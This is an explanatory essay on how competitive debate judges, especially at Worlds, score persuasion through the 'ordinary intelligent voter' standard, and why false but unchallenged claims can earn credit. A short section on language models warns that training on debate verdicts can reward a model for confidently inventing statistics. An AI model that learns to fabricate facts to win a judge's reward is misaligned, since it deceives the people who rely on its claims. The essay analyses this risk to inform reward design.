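# How competitive debate judges score persuasion, and what this means for AI judges and rewards

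## How a competitive debate works and who decides it

In competitive debating, teams argue for and against a set statement, and judges decide which team did better. Schools and universities run it much like a sport, with tournaments, league tables and champions. Debaters call the statement the motion, or in most American formats the resolution. The organisers assign the sides, a practice called switch-side debating, so a student may have to defend a policy she would vote against.

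Debate formats differ in how many teams take part, how long they prepare and who judges. In British Parliamentary debating (BP), four teams debate a motion they first saw fifteen minutes earlier. In policy debate, an American format, two teams argue over a resolution they have been researching for months.

### A British Parliamentary round

BP is the format of the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), which debaters call Worlds. The 2026 championship in Sofia had 337 teams from 121 institutions, according to Western Law (2026), the law school of a Canadian university that had a team there. The rules are in WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual*, which senior judges first compiled for the 2015 championship because, apart from a constitution, no single document explained how Worlds judging worked. Their successors have revised it since, with a major overhaul in 2021 and, WUDC reports,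 a further update by the judges in charge at Sofia. The description of a round below follows the early edition.

Each side of the motion has two teams of two speakers. Opening Government and Closing Government defend the motion, and Opening Opposition and Closing Opposition attack it. Each of the eight debaters speaks once, for seven minutes, and the sides alternate. The Opening teams finish before the Closing teams begin. Judges allow speakers a few extra seconds to finish a sentence and disregard everything after seven minutes and fifteen seconds.

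The two teams on each side are also rivals. *Debating at Oxford Schools* (Puthucheary and Gyula, 2025) tells school competitors that every team is trying to beat all three of the others. A Closing team therefore has to add something new that is consistent with its Opening team's case and, if possible, better. Puthucheary and Gyula give the example of a motion to remove all barriers to immigration. Opening Government might argue that free movement meets the economic needs of rich and poor countries, and Closing Government might then argue that people have a right to live where they choose. The last speaker for each side, the Whip, sums up the debate. The Opposition Whip may not add new arguments, because nobody speaks afterwards who could answer them.

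The senior judges who set the motions announce each one, along with the draw of rooms and positions, fifteen minutes before the debate. In that time the two partners on a team may talk only to each other and may not go online, so they argue from general knowledge and from reasoning they can do aloud. Puthucheary and Gyula warn beginners that statistics help less than they imagine, because neither the other teams nor the judge can check a figure during the round, and a judge who knows the correct figure has to set that specialist knowledge aside.

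Between the first and the sixth minute of a speech, opposing debaters may stand and offer a point of information, which is a question or comment of up to fifteen seconds. The speaker decides which to accept. WUDC expects each speaker to take two and treats one as the minimum. If a speaker rejects them all when many were offered, judges consider it a severe failure to engage and become somewhat less confident that the speaker's arguments would have survived an attack.

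The debate is then decided by a panel made up of a Chair, who runs the discussion, and other judges, called Wings, whose opinions count just as much. They have about fifteen minutes to rank the teams from first to fourth, without ties. They try to agree through discussion, but if they are still divided after roughly twelve minutes, they vote, and the Chair's vote breaks a tie. Puthucheary and Gyula describe a pairwise comparison, in which the judge compares each team with each of the other three. The team that beats all three comes first, the team that beats two comes second, and so on. No single mistake automatically puts a team last, because another team could make the same mistake and a worse one.

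First place earns three points, second two, third one and fourth none. The panel also gives each speaker a mark from 50 to 100, with 75 for an average speech at the tournament, and a higher-ranked team must have a higher combined mark for its two speakers. Worlds has traditionally had nine preliminary rounds. The organisers add up the team points, use speaker marks to break ties, and send the top teams (48 in the early edition) into knock-out rounds.

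Because judges rank the teams, a BP round can have a full and correct verdict without a winning side. For example, if Opening Government comes first and Closing Government comes last, the two Government teams have three points between them, and so do the two Opposition teams.

### A policy debate round

Policy debate is one of several American formats. The National Speech & Debate Association, which serves more than 140,000 students and coaches a year, has separate rules for policy, Public Forum, Lincoln-Douglas and Congressional Debate in its *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026). In policy debate, two teams of two compete. The affirmative team supports the resolution and the negative team opposes it, and every team argues both sides over a tournament. *The Code of the Debater* (Snider, 2008) is the standard introduction.

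Teams usually debate one resolution for the whole academic year. Snider's sample resolution is that Congress should adopt an education policy that significantly raises achievement in secondary schools. The wording is broad, and each affirmative team picks its own plan within it. Both sides have the year to collect evidence, mostly passages from published sources, which they copy out, file and read aloud in the round.

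Every debater gives a constructive speech to build arguments, then a shorter rebuttal to narrow them down and tell the judge why they add up to a win. After each constructive speech, a debater from the other team cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. Snider's timetable dates from 2008, and organisers vary the time limits.

| Order | Speech | Minutes | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|---|
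| 1 | First affirmative constructive | 8 (college 9) | Sets out a problem and a plan to solve it, in a text written before the debate |
| 2 | First negative constructive | 8 (college 9) | Attacks the plan and opens other lines of objection |
| 3 | Second affirmative constructive | 8 (college 9) | Answers, with the last chance to raise new affirmative issues |
| 4 | Second negative constructive | 8 (college 9) | Presses the attack, with the last chance to raise new negative issues |
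| 5 | First negative rebuttal | 4 | Covers different issues from the partner who has just spoken |
| 6 | First affirmative rebuttal | 4 | Answers all the negative's issues |
| 7 | Second negative rebuttal | 4 | Picks the issues that can win and weighs them against the rest |
| 8 | Second affirmative rebuttal | 4 | Does the same for the affirmative |

With cross-examination this comes to an hour in high school, about as long as a BP round, but the time pressure comes at different points. In the middle of the debate the negative gives two speeches, twelve minutes in all, with only a cross-examination between them. The first affirmative rebuttal speaker then has four minutes to respond to everything in them, and so has to be quick and keep good notes.

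The negative can win in several ways. It can argue that the plan would not work, or that it would cause some worse harm (a disadvantage). It can offer a better alternative (a counterplan) or attack the assumptions behind the affirmative's case (a critique). It can also argue that the plan is not an example of what the resolution calls for (topicality), and even an excellent plan can lose on this ground.

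At the end of a debate, the judge casts a ballot for one team. Preliminary rounds often have only one judge. Many judges are coaches or former debaters, and they follow explicit theories of what the ballot is for.

### Three questions a judge could answer

After a debate, a listener could ask which side is right, which side argued better, or which side would persuade an audience. Suppose the motion is "This House would raise the minimum wage", which Puthucheary and Gyula use for practice, and the Government side is right because, in the country under discussion, pay would go up and hardly anyone would lose a job.

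In the debate, the Government speakers tell the story of one cleaner and her children, and tell it well. They repeat that work deserves a decent wage. The Opposition speakers explain how a business with thin margins reacts when wages rise, first by cutting hours and then by not replacing people who leave. They add that a worker with no job is worse off than a worker on low pay, since she cannot provide for her family and may also lose her health insurance. A BP judge would put the Opposition ahead, because one family's story is weak evidence about a whole labour market and the Government never replied to the Opposition's arguments. An audience of two hundred low-paid workers might well side with the Government.

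In this debate, the Government is right and persuaded the audience, but the Opposition argued better. If the audience were mostly café owners, it might side with the Opposition, but that wouldn't change who is right or who argued better. If the wage rise would in fact have cost many jobs, the Opposition would also be right, even with the same speeches and the same audience reaction. Because there are only two sides, at least two of the three questions always have the same answer, but it can be any two.

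Whether a side is right can depend on both facts and values. Whether jobs would disappear is a question of fact, which economists could in principle settle. How many lost jobs would outweigh higher pay for everybody else is a question of value. Puthucheary and Gyula include motions that are almost entirely about values, such as one that calls it immoral to have children. They insist that these motions are still about what is true, so a team that argues only that the belief would be useful has missed the point. Debaters therefore argue about whether the motion is true, but judges don't rule on it.

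Judges decide who argued better. *Judges' Guideline* (Schut, 2007), a short introduction to BP judging, gives the example of a judge who opposes the death penalty and hears a debate on bringing it back across the European Union. She may not make the proposing side lose for failing to persuade her. The *Rules of World Individuals Debate*, for a small separate format that scores each speaker individually, compare debate with the courts, where the side with the better lawyer can still lose because the facts are against it.

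A debate's result reveals little about whether the motion is right, as the final at Sofia shows. The motion was "This House opposes the development of AI systems to optimise for human influence", according to WUDC's *Motions*, the list of topics from that championship. According to Achte Minute's *Sydney und Belgrade gewinnen WUDC 2026* (2026), a report in a German debating magazine, a team of two Sydney students won from Opening Government, arguing against such systems. The panel ranked them first of the four teams, but that doesn't show what the judges themselves think of the systems.

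It is harder to separate the better argument from the effect on an audience, since BP judges talk about persuasion all the time. The judges assess persuasion from the standpoint of an imagined "ordinary intelligent voter", a well-informed non-specialist who isn't fooled by fallacies, rather than by polling the audience.

### Truth, soundness and persuasiveness

A statement is true when things are as it describes them. An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. To logicians, "follows" means that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Arguments about wages or wars rarely meet that standard. Their premises support the conclusion only to some degree, so the fair test is whether they make it as likely as the speaker claims.

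A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, as the cleaner's story does if the wage rise is a good idea. One sound argument seldom settles a motion, because each side may have one. If a higher minimum wage improves some workers' lives but puts others out of work, the decision depends on which effect matters more. Debaters call that comparison weighing. Puthucheary and Gyula think weighing is closer to real life than the idea that one side has all the good arguments.

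Persuasiveness is how much reason a speech gives the judge's assumed listener to accept its side. WUDC bases it on how many plausible reasons a team offers and how clearly and forcefully its speakers explain them. The reasons need not be true, so an argument with a false premise can be very persuasive if the premise sounds right to a regular newspaper reader and no opponent challenges it. Measured persuasion, by contrast, is a speech's effect on real people, which researchers assess by asking listeners what they think before and after the speech.

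Debate rules tie persuasiveness more closely to valid reasoning than to true premises. Judges can tell from the speeches alone whether a conclusion follows and whether partners contradict each other, but checking premises is mostly the opponents' job. In BP, opponents have no sources to hand, so a false claim about an obscure country has a fair chance of going unchallenged. A false claim is riskier in policy debate, where opponents may have spent months reading about the subject.

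### Language models and rewards

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text of its own. Developers commonly train it further with a reward, a number that the training is set up to increase. The model writes an answer, a person or another program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is a debate verdict, with three points for first place and none for last, the training procedure receives only those points, so it favours true premises only as far as the judge does. If the model sometimes invents statistics and states them confidently, they will become more common in its speeches when the judge gives them credit and rarer when the judge reliably marks them down. Training won't find every weakness in a judge, because a habit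 has to appear in some answer before a reward can strengthen it, but a system that argues many thousands of rounds will find many of them. Human debaters also study their judges, and Snider has a chapter on collecting information about them and adapting to it. A student who does this still knows whether she made a figure up and may leave it out for reasons of her own, which a model does not get from further training on verdicts alone.

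## The ordinary intelligent voter: whose persuasion counts

BP judges rank teams by persuasiveness, which depends on the listener. A speech in favour of fishing quotas might persuade a marine biologist but not a trawler captain. WUDC therefore asks every judge to imagine the same listener, the ordinary intelligent voter. WUDC admits that this voter is unlike most, and perhaps all, real people.

### The description, clause by clause

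Section 2.1 of the manual's 2015 edition describes the voter as having no "pre-formed views on the topic of the debate". A judge who has marched against nuclear power must therefore listen to a debate about it as if she had never made up her mind. The voter still has beliefs about other things, for instance that it is bad when people fall ill, because speakers would have nothing to build on if the listener had no beliefs at all.

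The voter also "isn't convinced by sophistry, deception or logical fallacies". Sophistry is argument that sounds clever but misleads. Suppose a speaker says that crime fell after the government built more prisons, so the prisons must have cut crime. The voter notices that crime may have fallen for other reasons, so the judge gives the argument little credit even if the audience applauded it. Deception is harder to resist, because an invented statistic sounds like a genuine one. The voter can catch only the deceptions that a well-informed person without specialist knowledge would catch, so judges can't fully meet this part of the standard.

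The voter is open-minded and "concerned to decide how to vote". Unlike a sceptic, who can reject both sides until one proves its case, a voter has to choose, so judges look for the most compelling case and don't demand proof. The voter is also clever enough to follow a sophisticated argument, so a judge can't mark an argument down for being complicated if the speaker explained it.

Finally, the voter sticks to what the debaters present, "unless it patently contradicts common knowledge or is otherwise wildly implausible". This rules out most judge intervention, which is deciding a debate on knowledge, objections or preferences that the debaters did not raise. WUDC gives "Russia is a major oil producer" as an example of something the voter knows, so a judge can disregard a claim that Russia imports nearly all its oil, whether or not an opponent objects. The exception does not cover claims that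 are merely doubtful, and a team normally gets some credit for such a claim if no opponent answers it.

### What the voter knows

The voter reads newspapers often and in depth but does not read technical journals or specialist books. WUDC suggests that judges picture a bright university student whose subject is unrelated to the debate. This student knows that Syria is in the Middle East but not where the Iraqi government has moved its troops.

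Speakers may use facts the voter does not know if they explain them. In a debate about justice after civil wars, saying "look at Rwanda" adds very little unless the speaker explains that Rwandan communities held their own trials after the genocide, and why these could deal with far more suspects than the ordinary courts. A judge who wrote her dissertation on Rwanda has to discount the bare mention, even though she could fill in what the speaker left out. WUDC asks judges to be bold in discounting such hints, because crediting them gives a team an unfair advantage over the others.

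The same goes for jargon. The Laffer curve is the idea that, above some level, raising tax rates brings in less money. Debaters use the name as shorthand, but WUDC compares saying it to most people with "making some clever sounding noises". If a speaker doesn't explain a term such as "economic efficiency", the judge takes it in its everyday sense, not the more precise sense an economist would use.

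The voter also has no home country. Even if everyone in the room is Australian, a speaker who relies on Australia's compulsory voting has to explain it as she would to foreigners. Judges treat domestic slang as incomprehensible unless the voter could easily work out its meaning from the context. By contrast, the Reagan Foundation's *2027 Official Judge's Handbook*, for an American debate series, tells judges to take the perspective of "the average American voter". A speaker can expect that voter to recognize the First Amendment and perhaps feel some loyalty to it, but she has to explain to a BP panel what the amendment protects and why anyone in a country without it should care.

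Some motions give the voter a position. If the motion is "This House would, as Turkey, intervene in the Syrian Civil War", the voter decides as Turkey. A speaker who argues that the intervention would be good for American businesses must also show why Turkey should want that. Moral arguments can still persuade this voter, who does not assume that only national interest matters.

### Why judges imagine a listener

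In everyday life, people find a speech persuasive partly because it fits what they already believe and like. WUDC thinks this is a poor basis for judging a competition, because the results would depend as much on who the judges were as on how the teams debated. If most judges at a tournament favoured legalising drugs, a team that the organisers had assigned to oppose legalisation would start at a disadvantage.

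WUDC is as concerned about judges' tastes as about their beliefs. People who debate a lot come to enjoy certain jokes, references and styles of speaking. Voters rarely support a policy because its advocate was witty, so WUDC asks judges to behave as though a real policy were at stake. A joke can still help a team if it makes an argument clearer or more vivid.

A judge could misuse the ordinary intelligent voter standard by assuming that the voter is gullible. Suppose a speaker in a debate on immigration stirs up fear of foreigners without giving any reason to think they do harm. A judge might see through this but still call the speaker persuasive because it would work on voters. WUDC forbids judges to credit "irrational rabble-rousing" on the ground that the voter "would have fallen for it". It says that this reasoning leads to irrational conclusions, and that judges who use it usually overestimate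 how much cleverer they are than the voter.

The ban makes the voter a standard for speeches to meet, and a judge who predicts how a crowd would react is no longer applying that standard. Speakers can still appeal to emotion. WUDC compares a speaker who forecasts "a rise in subsistence level deprivation amongst lower decile groups" with one who says that the policy will push some of the poorest and most neglected people into life-threatening poverty. The blunter version is more persuasive because it conveys how much the outcome matters. Appeals to emotion or authority get little credit unless they have some rational bearing on the argument. The cleaner's story in the minimum wage debate therefore deserves some credit because it shows what low pay means in one household.

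### Older names and newer wording

Debaters were using an older name, the "average reasonable person", by 2012, when the *Monash Debating Review* published Tim Lees's article "Theology and the average reasonable person of British Parliamentary debating". The 2015 manual, which draws on guidelines that judges wrote for earlier championships, lists "average reasonable person" and "informed global citizen" as other names for the voter. The old name survives in school debating. The World Schools Debating Championships' *Judge Training*, adapted from a briefing for the 2023 event in Vietnam, puts it in brackets after "ordinary intelligent voter".

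The names suggest slightly different people. "Average" suggests a real person, who would have opinions on most motions and come from a particular country. "Reasonable" fits the description better, since it implies a standard that real people may not reach. "Voter" adds that the person has a decision to make.

The 2021 overhaul seems to have changed parts of the description of the ordinary intelligent voter. DebateUP's *Liga universitaria* (2025), the rules of a university league in Peru, contains a Spanish manual that judges developed from a translation of the 2021 text. The manual also incorporates work by the judges in charge of the 2022 and 2023 championships. WUDC's *Training Resources* describes the changes before the 2023 championship as minor amendments and clarifications.

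The Spanish manual gives the voter her own section, titled "la votante informada promedio" (the average informed voter). She now knows what a person would know from regularly reading, but not memorising, the front pages and world news of major international media during the year before the championship. For example, judges should know that some countries responded to Covid-19 with quarantines, at a cost to their economies, while others relied on social distancing, but they don't have to know the details of any one country's approach. The manual also states, as the 2015 description did not, that the voter regards neither side as indefensible. It keeps the Laffer curve, the voter's lack of a home country, her resistance to sophistry and the exception for common knowledge.

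Spanish-speaking judges both translated and amended the manual, so some of these differences may come from their amendments. WUDC's Sofia update came after that.

Listing the news outlets the voter reads makes the voter's knowledge easier to check. If two judges disagree about whether the voter has heard of a coup, they can look up whether it stayed in the headlines, which is easier than deciding what a person who reads "in depth" would remember. But the list can also skew that knowledge toward some regions. DebateUP names seven outlets as examples, of which six are American or European and the seventh is Al Jazeera. A voter who reads these knows more about an election in Ohio than about one in Zambia, so a debater from Zambia has to spend more of her seven minutes on background when she uses examples from home.

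### The judge who knows that a claim is false

Suppose a labour economist judges the minimum wage debate. A Government speaker says that all economists agree that minimum wages never reduce employment. Newspaper readers have seen economists disagree about this for years, so the judge can disregard the claim. The speaker then says that employment in Portugal rose by three per cent after one increase. The judge has studied that increase and knows that employment fell. The ordinary intelligent voter wouldn't know this, so the judge accepts the figure unless the Opposition challenges it.

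The Government speaker ends on the word "monopsony" without explaining it. A monopsony is a market in which one or a few employers can hold wages below what workers would earn if more firms competed for them. In such a market, a higher minimum wage need not reduce employment. The economist judging the debate knows this argument and thinks it is good, but she can't give the Government credit for it because the ordinary intelligent voter would have heard only an unfamiliar word. Her expertise must not help or hurt either team.

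The rule is the same in school debating. WSDC gives the example of a team that claims the United Kingdom produced a million electric cars last year. If the opposing team doesn't challenge the claim, a judge who works in the field and knows that the correct figure is 39,000 must not reject the argument on the basis of that knowledge. WSDC also forbids judges to penalise a team because the judges themselves thought of three good rebuttals that nobody made, or to supply better reasons for an argument whose speaker gave the wrong ones.

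One argument for this rule is that it gives the same verdict on the same speeches whether or not an economist is on the panel. Teams can't know in advance what their judges have studied, and they can't reply to an objection that occurs to a judge after the last speech. A judge's specialist knowledge may also be patchy. WUDC remarks that debaters pick up "halfway-there" economic and legal jargon, and many BP judges are or were debaters.

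The drawback is that a judge may knowingly let a false claim help a team win. After announcing the result, she can tell the speakers that the figure was wrong, but the result stands. She must also work out what people outside her field know, which is difficult because a fact she has taught for ten years may feel like common knowledge. Judges can also disagree about how to apply the word "patently". If newspapers had recently reported that British factories built fewer than a million cars of all kinds, one judge could argue that the voter would see through the claim about electric cars. Another judge on the same panel could reply that few readers remember production figures.

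### The voter's own premises

Setting aside specialist facts is a fairly clear idea, but it is less clear how a listener could set aside values, because every argument about what to do depends on some claim about what matters.

Religious argument is a good test. Sam Block, who edited the 2012 volume of the Monash Debating Review, wrote in his editorial that Lees's article on theology made a strong case for admitting new types of reasoning into BP debates. In a debate on bringing back the death penalty, Opening Government might argue that the Bible prescribes death for murder, and Closing Government might make the retributive argument that murderers deserve to die whatever the effect on crime.

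A judge who follows WUDC will probably discount the biblical premise, because she is not allowed to presume that the voter has any particular cultural or other background, including a religious one. She will probably give the retributive premise more credit, since WUDC counts "widely shared moral intuitions" among the reasons a speaker can offer. Yet many people around the world accept the authority of scripture, and many reject retribution. A judge who discounts one premise and credits the other is assuming that the voter holds a particular view about what can justify an execution.

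Judges have some reason to treat the retributive premise differently from the biblical one. People of any faith or none can argue about what murderers deserve, and the Opposition can test their intuitions with cases, such as a killer who was himself abused as a child. The biblical premise requires listeners to accept an authority before the argument can start. But a speaker who has to say why the guilty should suffer, even when their suffering does no good, will eventually appeal to what most listeners already feel. The difference is then mainly that judges expect more listeners to share the feeling than the faith, and in some countries that expectation is wrong.

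Religion can still enter a BP debate in other ways. A speaker can point out that many citizens of a country are religious and predict how they would react to a law. A motion can also ask the voter to decide as the Catholic Church, just as it can ask the voter to decide as Turkey, and then scripture has weight from the beginning.

WUDC does guard against one hidden premise, the utilitarian assumption that the best policy is the one with the best consequences. Teams may argue about the right moral standard, and a judge may not simply apply her own. On a motion to invade North Korea, the Opposition might show that war is wrong regardless of its benefits. The benefits the Government lists then count for little until the Government explains why they should matter. The judge should still hesitate to dismiss them altogether, because teams rarely prove a moral standard beyond doubt. If all the teams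 accept the same standard, the judge accepts it too.

WSDC gives judges a sequence for ranking the issues in a debate. They look first for what the teams openly agreed was important, then for what the teams seemed to agree on, and then for the reasons each team gave for putting one issue above another. If the teams gave no such reasons, the judge ranks the issues herself, "not as your personal self" but as the average reasonable person. One measure WSDC suggests is the number of people affected. Even using that measure is a moral choice, because a listener who cared most about the worst-off might prefer a large benefit for a few destitute families to a small benefit for everyone. Leaving this choice until last limits how often the voter's own values decide a debate, but it can't make the voter neutral.

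### Motions on which real voters mostly agree

Suppose that nine in ten voters in some country think selling a kidney should be illegal, and the motion is to legalise the trade. A Government team would start far behind in front of a local audience. In front of BP judges it starts level, because the ordinary intelligent voter they imagine has no view on the topic. This is fair to students who did not choose their side, but it means that winning such a debate is weak evidence of how the same speeches would do in a referendum.

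The Opposition can't win by pointing out that nearly everyone is against the idea. But it can argue that a human body is not merchandise, because WUDC accepts widely shared intuitions as reasons. The majority's opinion then counts as one argument among others, and the Government can answer it, perhaps by saying that society already pays people to take dangerous jobs.

But an intuition can be almost identical to a view on the motion. The voter has no view on whether selling a kidney is wrong, but might well believe that some things should not be for sale. The belief that parts of the body should not be for sale lies somewhere in between, and WUDC's description includes no test for classifying it. A judge who shares that belief will find it easy to class it as common sense, while a judge who doesn't may think the Opposition had to prove it.

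### Judging on the voter's behalf

A person who perfectly matched the description of the ordinary intelligent voter might still be a bad judge. She could finish a debate convinced that the Government was right without knowing which of the two Government teams had persuaded her. Debate rules also sometimes require judges to ignore what persuaded the voter. If the Opposition Whip introduces a strong new argument in the last speech, it might change the voter's mind, but the judge has to disregard it.

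Assessing who persuaded the voter is therefore a different task from being the voter. The judge keeps notes, checks whether speakers have answered each other, applies the rules and compares four teams. According to WUDC, thinking as the voter "does not absolve us from our responsibilities to actually judge the debate". WSDC's model judge is the average reasonable person on the topic and an expert on the rules.

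In the same 2012 volume, Block's "Not a judgement call: why we simply shouldn't use lay adjudicators" opposes recruiting real members of the public as judges. Lay judges bring their own opinions and nationalities, and some will fall for the rabble-rouser. Their advantage is that they know whether they understood a word like "monopsony", while a trained judge has to guess whether a newspaper reader would have. Their reactions are therefore good evidence about clarity, but much weaker evidence about which team had the better reasons.

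A more serious objection to the device is that a judge can present her own reaction as the voter's. "I didn't believe the second argument" is plainly a personal reaction, and a colleague can ask about it. "The ordinary intelligent voter wouldn't have believed the second argument" sounds like a finding, although it may be the same reaction. The judge may not notice the substitution herself, since she has only her own mind to imagine the voter with, and nobody can check her claim by asking the voter.

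Panels provide some protection, especially if the judges come from different countries and disagree about what is obvious, and so does requiring judges to explain their decision to the teams. Both safeguards work best on questions of fact. If the Chair says the voter wouldn't have believed a claim, a Wing can ask what common knowledge it contradicts. If the Chair can't name any, the disbelief is probably the Chair's own. When judges disagree about how much a broken promise matters compared with a lost job, they have no common knowledge to consult. They can look again at what the teams said about it, but if the teams said nothing, each judge has only her own idea of the voter, and the panel may have to vote.

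## How British Parliamentary judges give credit to arguments

A judge who has taken the ordinary intelligent voter's standpoint still has to rank the teams on their eight speeches. The 2015 edition of the WUDC manual sets out a method for this, and its central rule is that teams win by being persuasive about the burdens of their side, within the rules of the format. A burden is something a team has to show to make its case on the motion.

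### Reasons and how speakers explain them

Debaters use "analysis" or "matter" for the reasons in a speech, and "style" or "manner" for how the speaker conveys them. A reason can be a logical explanation, a piece of evidence, an account of what causes what, or a moral intuition that most people share. It can also be a damaging implication of the opponents' argument, or an emotional response that shows why an outcome matters. WUDC ranks none of these above the others, so a statistic doesn't automatically beat an explanation. A reason becomes stronger when the speaker states it more precisely and explains it in more detail. This rewards careful speakers, but it can also reward those who invent details.

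Judges give no credit for the number of arguments, or for how clever or interesting they are. A team with one well-explained argument can beat a team with five poorly explained ones.

WUDC doesn't treat style as a separate criterion. Judges give no credit for a sentence that offers no reason, however well the speaker delivers it, or for a good reason they can't understand. In a debate on free buses, for example, the line "a city is only as good as its buses" may get applause, but it gives the judges no reason to abolish fares. Good style makes a reason easy to follow, states it exactly and conveys why it matters. An accent or fast speech counts against a speaker only if the judges can't make out the words despite their best efforts.

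Emotional language can help convey why a reason matters, and WUDC defends it on that ground. It calls the idea that judges could assess arguments by cold logic alone "beguiling but erroneous". To decide whether a policy is good, a listener has to judge how much its outcomes matter. A speaker who says that a cancer patient will miss her treatment because she can't afford the bus tells the voter something that "reduced access to health services" leaves out.

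But the same sentence can make an outcome seem more important than it is. For example, the hospital may already pay its patients' fares. Judges should give the patient's story credit because it is relevant to the argument. A judge who knows nothing about the hospital can't tell that the speaker has exaggerated, so the speaker's opponents have to point it out.

### Credit until someone answers

WUDC says judges apply "very minimal standards" when they assess whether a reason is plausible and how much it supports the argument. If a claim isn't wildly implausible or contradictory, it is at least somewhat persuasive, and judges credit it unless another team successfully rebuts it. This low bar leaves judges less room to mark down arguments they dislike, but it also lets many false claims earn credit.

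Claims that no ordinary intelligent voter would believe give little or no support. Yet WUDC also warns speakers not to expect judges to refute claims for them, even seriously implausible ones. Its guidance covers the easier cases. Opponents can reasonably ignore a far-fetched remark if it was marginal to the speech and they had stronger material to answer, but they should rebut a far-fetched argument if a team rests its whole case on it. If they don't, the judge has to give the argument little credit without doing the opponents' work for them, and two careful judges could disagree about how far to discount it.

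Speakers can also make a claim look better supported than it is. *Systemic Means of Persuasion and Argument Evaluation* (Będkowski and Rogowska, 2024) uses a collection of competitive debates to study phrases such as "doctors agree that", which signal that reasons exist without giving them. Listeners usually process these phrases with mental shortcuts. A BP judge should give them little credit, since the voter wants to know why the doctors agree. But when the bar for plausibility is so low, a confident "experts agree" may be enough for a doubtful claim to clear it.

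Judges can notice a contradiction even if no opponent points it out. If one Opening Government speaker says many drivers will switch to free buses, and her partner says the policy is cheap because it will attract few new passengers, the team can't get full credit for both arguments. The judge may disregard both, disregard one, or treat both as weaker or narrower than the speakers intended.

Rebuttal is anything that shows an opposing argument to be wrong, irrelevant, insufficient or less important than the speaker's own. Speakers don't have to label it, and it can come anywhere in a speech. Judges follow each important argument through the debate to see whether the other side answered it adequately. If nobody did, they have considerable reason to favour the team that made it, though they still have to compare it with other unanswered arguments.

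This rule, which resembles the treatment of dropped arguments in American policy debate, matters most for Opening Government. That team finishes speaking with the third speech, and later speakers may spend the rest of the debate on something else. WUDC says that "the debate moved on from them" is not a reason for the team to lose. Its unanswered arguments have the same force at the end as when the speakers made them, and a team in this position should very often beat the teams on the other side. WUDC adds that when a team thinks it did well but ranks low, the reason is often that it ignored other teams' key arguments.

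### Arguments that bear on the motion

An irrelevant argument gets no credit, however plausible it is. WUDC illustrates how a motion creates a burden of proof with a proposal to vaccinate law-abiding people first in a major epidemic. The Government has to show that they should get priority during such an epidemic, but not that they should get it at other times or that nobody else should be vaccinated. An Opposition speaker can't increase this burden just by claiming that it is heavier.

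Teams can also take on burdens through their own arguments. On the motion that assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy, the Opposition might argue that assassination breaks international law. It then has to show that breaking international law makes an act illegitimate. If the Government concedes that assassination is illegal but argues that some illegal acts are legitimate, the Opposition gains nothing from further proof of illegality, because the teams now disagree about whether illegal acts can be legitimate.

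Some true statements are irrelevant from the start. When a motion proposes a policy, for example, the Opposition can't object that real politicians would never pass it, because the debate is about whether they should.

Judges assess an issue's importance by how central the teams made it to the debate and how well they explained why it matters. A judge who thinks pollution is the most serious issue in transport policy does not give it extra weight for that reason.

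### When a team could not answer

In a four-team debate, some teams have little chance to reply to each other. The hardest teams to compare are on a diagonal, such as Opening Government and Closing Opposition. Opening Government's speakers have finished before Closing Opposition starts, so they can respond only if a Closing Opposition speaker accepts a point of information. The Opposition Whip may also explain something in a new way when no speakers are left to reply.

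The judge then estimates how well the material would have held up if the other team had been able to attack it. To compare Opening Government with Closing Opposition, she first asks whether anything Opening Government said already counts against Closing Opposition's case and, if so, whether Closing Opposition dealt with it. She also checks whether Closing Opposition's speakers accepted points of information from Opening Government, since shutting out a team with relevant material is unpersuasive in itself. She has to do some of the reasoning herself, but WUDC tries to keep that to a minimum. Ideally, she uses only the teams' own material or very minor extensions of it.

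WUDC calls this a last resort. If the teams have compared their arguments themselves, the judge shouldn't replace their comparison with her own.

### One false claim in three versions of a debate

Suppose the motion is "This House would make city buses free". Opening Government argues that fares keep poor people from jobs and clinics, and that a free service will be safe from cuts because everyone will use and defend it. Opening Opposition argues that free buses attract people who used to walk, so the buses fill up and the cars stay on the road. Closing Government argues that the air will be cleaner because drivers will switch to the bus, but doesn't answer the point about walkers. Closing Opposition argues that a service without fare income depends entirely on the council, which will cut routes in the first year money is short and strand the poorest passengers.

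Closing Opposition also names a town as an example and says its council abolished fares, then cut a quarter of the bus routes within three years. In fact the town kept every route. A newspaper reader wouldn't know that, and most people expect cuts when a service loses income, so the claim is plausible.

In one version of the debate, the opponents ignore the claim. The first Closing Opposition speaker uses it to answer Opening Government's point that everyone will defend a free service. She accepts a point of information from Opening Government, but they ask about something else, and the Government Whip spends his speech on clean air, so the judge has to credit the claim. Closing Opposition comes first because it answered an opposing team and gave a reason to think the policy will hurt the people it is meant to help. Opening Government comes second because its argument about jobs and clinics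 is good but now looks less secure. Opening Opposition comes third and Closing Government last.

In another version, the Government Whip rebuts the claim. If he just says that the town kept its routes, he is telling the truth, but the judge can't check either side's assertion and can only decide which speaker was more precise and believable. A better reply is that councils also cut routes in towns with fares, and that Closing Opposition hasn't explained why free travel caused these cuts. If the Opposition Whip has no good answer, the example supports very little and Closing Opposition's main argument is much weaker. The team then comes last, behind Opening Government, Opening Opposition and Closing Government. This reply would have weakened the argument just as much if the story had been true.

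In a third version, the first Closing Opposition speaker makes the general argument about council budgets but doesn't mention the town. The Opposition Whip brings up the town in the last minute of the last speech, when the rules no longer allow points of information, so nobody can answer. The judge would have to ignore a new argument, but this is probably a new example of an old one, so she considers how well it would have held up if opponents could have replied. Opening Government had given a reason to expect that councils would not dare to cut a free service. The Whip's example counts against that, but he didn't explain why the cuts happened or why other councils would do the same. The judge gives the example some credit, but less than if opponents had had a chance to answer it and hadn't. She ranks Closing Opposition second, behind Opening Government.

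| What happens to the false claim | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents can answer it and don't | Closing Opposition | Opening Government | Opening Opposition | Closing Government |
| The Government Whip rebuts it | Opening Government | Opening Opposition | Closing Government | Closing Opposition |
| Nobody has a chance to answer it | Opening Government | Closing Opposition | Opening Opposition | Closing Government |

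Another panel might put Closing Opposition third in the rebutted version, since its general point about budgets still has some force. On the rankings in the table, the same false story earns its team three points, none or two, depending on what the other teams did and when they heard it. A team that knew the story was false would have done better to tell it early, and hope the other side was too busy to rebut it, than to save it for the end.

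### Where truth enters

Facts about the world affect a BP verdict only if the voter would know them or a debater brings them up. If Closing Opposition had said that London has no buses, the judge could have rejected the claim without a rebuttal from another team, because it contradicts common knowledge.

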